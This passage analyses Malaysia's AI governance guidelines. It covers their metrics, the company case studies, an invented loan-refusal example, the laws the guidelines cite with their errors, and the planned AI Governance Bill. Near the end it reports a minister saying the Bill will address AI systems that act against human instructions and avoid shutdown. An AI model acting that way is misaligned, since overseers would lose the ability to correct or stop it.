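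The suggested tools for collecting data include three programs for web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. In Part B, MOSTI gives web scraping as an example of opaque data collection that can create legal liability. Scraping is lawful in some cases, but developers need advice on which ones, and in Part C MOSTI says only that they should source data ethically and respect privacy rules.

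Part C also addresses a contractor whose client has not asked for responsible AI, a situation MOSTI admits is difficult. It suggests that the contractor explain the risks to the client's managers and buyers, negotiate contract clauses on ethics and transparency, and set an example by following the principles in its own work. These suggestions are realistic about the contractor's limited power over the client, but the ministry does not say what to do if the client refuses, or when to turn down the job. The sample code of ethics in Appendix 8 has a stronger solution. Under it, organisations that buy AI must require their vendors to follow the guidelines, so the contractor would not have to persuade the client.

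### Measuring the principles

MOSTI considers a performance index "of utmost importance" for sector players and says it can measure adherence to all seven principles. The table of examples on page 88 covers only five, omitting transparency and accountability, although Appendix 7 has a sample measure for each.

Some of the samples are workable, such as demographic parity, a fairness measure that compares outcomes across groups. If a bank approved 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap would be 15 percentage points. The bank could then investigate that gap, though the ministry does not say how large a gap is acceptable or what to do if the applicants' finances differ.

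Other samples measure the wrong thing. The safety index in Appendix 7 covers air and water quality, pollution and ecosystems, none of which would change if a self-driving car hit a pedestrian. The table on page 88 adds crime rates and an aviation safety index. The happiness index rates cities on factors including transport, education and housing, so a developer couldn't tell how much a chatbot had contributed to the score. MOSTI suggests measuring privacy by asking users how they perceive it, but users who haven't heard about a data leak may be satisfied.

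The guidelines' method for assessing risk is a poor fit for most companies. The ministry adapts six steps that it credits to the American standards institute NIST. The first is to consider the effect on national or homeland security, and several others concern how an adversary could exploit the system. Security matters to a bank or a school, but an AI system can also harm people when nobody is attacking it. In 2025, Sinar Project wrote that Malaysia's national framework had broad ethical principles but urgently needed "operational assurances".

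### Four companies describe themselves

In the case studies after the practical advice in Part C, the four companies match their products to the seven principles. The table lists the most useful detail and the least convincing claim from each case.

| Company | Product | Most useful detail | Least convincing claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE AI | Remote identity checks | External tests of its face recognition and of its checks that a live person is present | "No bias" in its data, without error rates for different groups |
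| PETRONAS | Search and chat for company data | People review and correct results; the company tracks where data came from | Human benefit means that staff find documents more easily |
| Anhsin Technology | School chatbot for teachers, parents and children | A list of the personal data it collects | Only Anhsin handles the data, stored locally, although the product lists an OpenAI access key |
| TIME dotCom | Cloud computing | Data stay under Malaysian jurisdiction | Fairness means free data transfer |

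PETRONAS gives the best account of its working methods, perhaps because it is describing an internal tool and has less reason to promote it. WISE AI and TIME dotCom each claim to be the "ONLY" Malaysian company of their kind. WISE AI also cites a "FAR" of under 5%, presumably its false acceptance rate, the share of impostors that the system lets through. The true figure may be much lower, but a rate of 5% would let through one impostor in 20, which would be a serious problem for a bank.

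The Anhsin case needed closer checking because it involves children. An OpenAI access key normally lets a product send text to OpenAI's servers, which is hard to reconcile with keeping all the data local unless the company removes personal information first. The case study does not explain this, and it lists the product as still awaiting MOSTI's approval. None of the four companies reports a complaint, a failed test or a difficult choice between two principles, though other developers could learn more from these than from a list of successes.

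### An invented example: a refused loan

Suppose Aminah, who runs a food stall, applies for a loan of RM20,000 through her bank's app, and an AI system that the bank bought from a software supplier refuses her. MOSTI's examples of ethical problems in Section 2 include cases like hers, in which customers want to know why an algorithm denied them credit.

Under Part A, a bank customer should be told when an algorithm has made a decision about them. They can then ask for an explanation, object, speak to a human, complain to an authority and seek compensation, but only if the bank tells them it used AI. The guidelines place almost no obligations on the customer.

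The bank is an end user of the supplier's product. It is also a policy maker if it sets rules for its suppliers, and a developer if its staff retrain the model. It should disclose its use of AI, explain the refusal, audit the system for bias and decide which of its managers is responsible. As a deployer, it must also have a process for handling Aminah's objection.

The supplier should train the model on representative data, test it for discrimination and keep monitoring it. Under Part C's advice on data sharing, the supplier should also tell the bank where the data came from, how it trained the model and how the model should behave. Without this information, the bank could not give Aminah a proper explanation.

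Suppose the model marked Aminah down because of her address. The supplier had trained it on the bank's old records, which contained few successful loans from her district. The bank and the supplier could blame each other, since the bank provided the data and the supplier built the model. Part C makes the supplier responsible for the system's outcomes, while Part A requires both developers and deployers to make consumer rights available. MOSTI does not say which of them should compensate Aminah, or whether a refused loan counts as damage.

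Her other rights are uncertain too. The sample code of ethics tells developers to explain decisions "where appropriate", but also to keep intellectual property in AI strictly confidential, so the supplier could refuse to reveal how the model weighs an address. The right to "interact with a human" does not require that the human can change the decision, so a call-centre worker who reads the refusal aloud would satisfy it.

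Malaysia has also held consultations on automated decision-making, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Malaysia Charts Its Digital Course*. Binding rules could settle some of these questions, but a bank can follow the guidelines without waiting for such rules. Its contract with the supplier can specify who explains a refusal, who pays for a mistake and what information the supplier must hand over, and the bank can give its own staff the power to reverse the decision.

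## Legal force and use since the launch

Ignoring the guidelines is not in itself illegal. MOSTI calls them voluntary in Section 1, and they set no penalties and assign no regulator to enforce them. Part C advises developers to report to regulators but creates no legal duty to do so. The guidelines become binding only through something else, such as an Act that covers the same matters or a contract that requires a supplier to follow them.

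The guidelines are voluntary, but their wording often suggests that they are binding. Most of the consumer rights in Part A contain the word "must", and one states that developers and deployers "must establish systems" to make the rights available. Someone who read only the page on consumer rights could easily think that they already had all of them. Elsewhere in Part A, MOSTI writes that the guidelines "will be voluntarily adopted by all users", where "will be" sounds like a requirement despite the word "voluntarily".

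Ministers also described the text differently on launch day. Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof called it a framework for industry and a code of ethics "as a regulatory measure", according to the Vietnamese newspaper Đại biểu Nhân dân. Science minister Chang Lih Kang said it was an initial reference and not a legal requirement, according to The Star. He said companies should treat it as "a discipline to adhere to" and hoped that parliament would eventually legislate parts of it. Chang's description matches the text better, though Fadillah may have used "regulatory" loosely to mean guiding behaviour.

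### The laws behind the principles

Chang justified not legislating at once by saying that existing laws were adequate. But in Part B, his ministry, MOSTI, writes that the application of existing laws to AI "often falls short" and that data privacy and non-discrimination laws need adjusting. In Part C, it lists the lack of an AI regulatory framework as a barrier to adoption. MOSTI also says, however, that current laws provide general support for the seven principles, and Appendix 3 gives examples for each principle.

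| Principle | Laws listed by MOSTI | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Consumer Protection Act 1999; Malaysian Code on Corporate Governance; Industrial Relations Act 1967; Employment Act 1955 | Relevant to unfair trading and disputes at work; the governance code is not an Act |
| Reliability, safety and control | Digital Signature Act 1997; Consumer Protection Act 1999; Electronic Commerce Act 2006 | Consumer law covers faulty products; the other two deal with electronic signatures and transactions |
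| Privacy and security | Personal Data Protection Act 2010; Computer Crimes Act 1997; Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | The closest match |
| Inclusiveness | Social Inclusion Act 2014 | Never became law |
| Transparency | Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission Act 2009; Electronic Government Activities Act 2007 | Neither requires anyone to explain an algorithm |
| Accountability | Intellectual Property Corporation of Malaysia Act 2002; Telemedicine Act 1997 | The first set up the intellectual property office; the second never took effect |
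| Human benefit and happiness | Human Rights Commission of Malaysia Act 1999 | Set up a commission that can investigate and advise but not punish |

The Social Inclusion Act is the most serious error, because it is the only law listed for inclusiveness. It is also the only Act in the table without an Act number, and it was a private member's bill that never passed. In DAP Malaysia's *Why I am supporting the tabling of the Social Inclusion Act 2014*, an MP who seconded the bill credits two campaign groups with drafting it. One of them, Saya Anak Bangsa Malaysia, was still asking for such a law in 2018. Free Malaysia Today's *Activist group calls for anti-poverty law* (2018) quotes its co-founder, Haris Ibrahim, as saying the speaker had "shot it down" in 2014. The bill was mainly about poverty, so even if it had passed, it might have done little for a blind user who couldn't operate an app.

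The Telemedicine Act received royal assent on 18 June 1997, but the text in the World Intellectual Property Organization's database, *Telemedicine Act 1997* (1997), has a blank space for the date of coming into operation. *Malaysia* (2024), a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, confirms that the Act never came into operation and reports a proposal to abolish it. Comments on the proposal were due by 30 November 2024, ten weeks after the launch of the guidelines.

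The Cybercrimes Bill 2026 would repeal another law in the table, the Computer Crimes Act, and replace it with a broader one. The Act covers a narrow set of offences, such as unauthorised access to computers, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Cybercrimes Bill 2026* (2026). By late July 2026 both houses of parliament had passed the bill and it was awaiting royal assent, Universiti Malaya (2026) reported. MOSTI's table predates the bill and now needs updating.

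A longer list in Part B has more mistakes. Its 21 entries include the Consumer Protection Act twice, the 1997 corruption law that the Anti-Corruption Commission Act replaced, and the Women and Girls Protection Act 1973, which the Child Act 2001 repealed. The oddest entry is the Adoption Act 1952, which is about adopting children. MOSTI introduces the list as laws relevant to "the adoption of AI principles", so someone may have searched for the word "adoption".

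The table does not support the claim that existing law backs all seven principles. No law supports inclusiveness, and none supports accountability by deciding who pays when an AI system causes harm. Some of the listed laws do apply to AI. For example, the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) still applies to a company that leaks customers' data through a chatbot. The ministry also warns readers not to treat the table as an exclusive legal reference.

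### Which consumer rights the law already provided

The gap matters most for the consumer rights in Part A. Consumers could use seven of these rights themselves, and the table below compares those seven with the PDPA, as amended in 2024, and with consumer and court rules.

| Right in Part A | Basis in Malaysian law |
|---|---|
| To know when an algorithm uses their data | Partial: companies must give notice of why they process data and who may receive it, but need not mention an algorithm |
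| To object and get an explanation | Partial: people can withdraw consent, or object to processing that causes unwarranted damage or distress, but have no general right to an explanation of a decision |
| To have their data deleted | Partial: companies must not keep data longer than necessary, but people have no general right to deletion on request |
| To deal with a human | None |
| To get redress and compensation | Partial: the Consumer Protection Act gives remedies for faulty goods and services, but the PDPA has no express right to compensation |
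| To seek redress as a group | Partial: court rules let one person sue on behalf of others with the same interest |
| To complain to an authority | Yes: the Personal Data Protection Commissioner, or the Tribunal for Consumer Claims |

The 2024 amendment added duties to report data breaches and appoint data protection officers, and a right for people to move their data from one company to another. It did not add a right to human involvement in automated decisions or to an explanation of them. In the sample code of ethics, MOSTI cites a similar right from the European Union's data protection regulation, the right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means.

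The PDPA, the main privacy law, also gives people the least help against government agencies, which the guidelines address at length. The Act covers commercial transactions and exempts the federal and state governments. A bank customer can complain about how the bank handled her data. But if a government system rejected someone's welfare application, that person could not use the Act against the ministry that ran the system.

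### For and against a voluntary text

Chang argued that AI was advancing so quickly that industry needed voluntary guidance as a common reference before new laws arrived. In The Star's *Expert*, published the day after the launch, cybersecurity consultant Fong Choong Fook said that turning ethics into law would be very difficult for now because AI was so fluid. He added that Malaysia was only beginning to use AI, so this was a good time for a code that would have the ethics "ingrained from the start".

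Speed is the better of these arguments. MOSTI could publish guidelines without a vote in parliament and can correct them the same way, which is useful for a text with this many errors. The argument from fluidity is weaker because a law can require that someone test a model, or that a bank explain why it refused a loan, without specifying how the model works.

Azree Nazri of Universiti Putra Malaysia was more critical. In the same article, he said that limiting the guidelines to government entities would reduce their impact and could leave practices fragmented, since private companies lead most AI development. He suggested tax breaks, grants and recognition programmes to encourage companies to adopt the guidelines. He also compared the guidelines to an airspace law "without airports and airplanes", because, he said, Malaysia had no AI infrastructure of its own.

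Azree's premise is wrong, at least as The Star reports it. Part C is written for private developers and suppliers, and even Part B counts companies such as PETRONAS as policy makers. He was in a good position to know this, because the acknowledgements list him as a representative of the Artificial Intelligence Society Malaysia. But his worry about fragmentation is still justified, because companies can ignore the guidelines, and those that adopt them can interpret the principles differently. Incentives might persuade more companies to adopt them, but the government would then need a way to check which ones deserved the grant.

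The guidelines themselves contain the strongest argument against relying on voluntary guidance. MOSTI argues in Part B that without regulation, the market might favour the cheapest solutions over the most ethical. A company that pays for bias audits has higher costs than a rival that skips them, and voluntary guidelines can't require the rival to do the same. They also don't give people who are harmed a way to seek redress. Aminah, the food-stall owner in the invented example, could show that her bank had ignored every principle and still have no claim unless it had also broken a law or a contract.

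### What has come of the guidelines

The clearest sign of use is the *Practical Guide* on the government's AI website, which takes its seven principles from the AIGE. The guide comes from the National AI Office, which the government planned to open in November 2024. According to the International Science Council, the office is meant to build up Malaysia's AI capabilities, encourage sectors to work together, strengthen the digital economy and improve public services. Promoting AI is therefore a large part of its work.

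The guide makes an important improvement on the AIGE in how it defines the people involved. In the National AI Office's definitions, a developer designs or produces an AI system, a deployer uses one, whether built in-house or bought, and an end user interacts with it. An AI actor is anyone with a direct or indirect role in at least one stage of the system's life. The AIGE classed a bank that bought a loan-scoring system as an end user, along with its own customers. The guide more sensibly classes the bank as a deployer and the customers as end users.

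The guide also applies the principles stage by stage. Fairness means using representative data during data collection and algorithms that don't perpetuate bias during model building. The National AI Office describes verification and validation, the checks before deployment, as the most extensive stage and one that organisations often overlook. This stage-by-stage approach is better than the life cycle in Part C, which lists fairness as a measure only once the system is in operation. But the guide is still voluntary, and its definitions of the principles are "meant to be broad", so it does not supply the operational definitions that MOSTI promised.

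It is much less clear how many organisations follow either text. In May 2025 Chang said his ministry had consulted all relevant industry stakeholders and they had agreed to comply, according to The Vibes' *AI Governance Guidelines set as interim regulatory reference* (2025). The report does not name them or describe what they agreed to do, and it misdates the launch to September 2023. A proper evaluation would have to count actions companies had taken, such as audits completed or complaints resolved, and Chang gave no such figures.

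### From guidelines to a Bill

Chang also said in May 2025 that the government had no clear timeline for a law, but that its "ultimate goal" was for the guidelines to "eventually be enforced as law". He said the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Penal Code could apply to misuse of AI in the meantime.

A different ministry, the Digital Ministry, is now drafting an AI Governance Bill that would regulate AI systems throughout their life cycle, along with the people who develop and deploy them, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026) reported that Digital minister Gobind Singh Deo described the bill as a preventive layer on top of existing laws. The bill moves away from Chang's position at the launch that existing laws were adequate.

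In September 2026, Gobind expected to table the Bill that quarter or by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By October he was talking about early 2027. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) adds that high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight. The guidelines reproduced the European Union's risk tiers without saying whether Malaysia should adopt them, so the Bill's definition of "high-risk" will be one of its most important parts.

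The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026) reported that developers of chatbots and apps for children would have to design them to be safe, assess their risks regularly and screen out harmful material. Gobind told parliament on 24 November that the government was also working on crisis protocols and mandatory response mechanisms, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The risks he mentioned included children becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions. The guidelines offer little guidance on this risk, although it would fit under their principle of human benefit and happiness.

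The Bill would also set up a system for reporting AI incidents, so that the government could look for patterns and improve safeguards. If three banks' systems made the same mistake today, each bank might treat it as a one-off, whereas an authority that saw all three reports could warn other banks. Gobind has said the mechanisms would work through existing channels in each sector, with the health ministry covering mental health and the women, family and community development ministry covering social protection. The system's effectiveness will depend largely on who has to report and how serious an incident must be before it is reported.

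Since the Bill has yet to reach parliament, ministers' statements are the best guide to how it compares with the seven principles.

| Principle | Measures announced for the Bill |
|---|---|
| Fairness | No specific duty announced |
| Reliability, safety and control | Safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems |
| Privacy and security | Measures against misuse of people's identities |
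| Inclusiveness | No specific duty announced |
| Transparency | Incident reporting, but no announced right to an explanation |
| Accountability | People or organisations answer for harm or risk from the use of AI |
| Human benefit and happiness | Safety features and content filters in children's chatbots |

On this evidence, the Bill is mainly a safety law. Its clearest advance is on accountability. In Awani's Malay-language report *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026), Gobind says the Bill will hold people or organisations accountable for harm. That rules out blaming the AI system, but it does not yet settle how a bank and its supplier would share responsibility. Aminah might still be no better off, because an incident report could help the government identify a biased lending model without getting her an explanation or a loan.

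The government's view of human control over AI has also changed. In October 2026 Gobind said the Bill would address the risk that AI systems could act against human instructions and avoid being shut down, according to Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* (2026). The Digital Ministry now treats this risk as a matter for legislation, whereas MOSTI had put it under the heading "Alleged Catastrophic Dangers" two years earlier.

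The government is developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute, under a body called AI Malaysia, to research and test for safety risks and to develop evaluation methods and standards for different sectors, according to Xinhua. The institute could settle some questions that MOSTI left open, such as what counts as a "robustly" tested system. However, it is not the independent advisory agency that MOSTI proposed in Part B, and Gobind did not mention any power to order a company to fix or withdraw an unsafe product.
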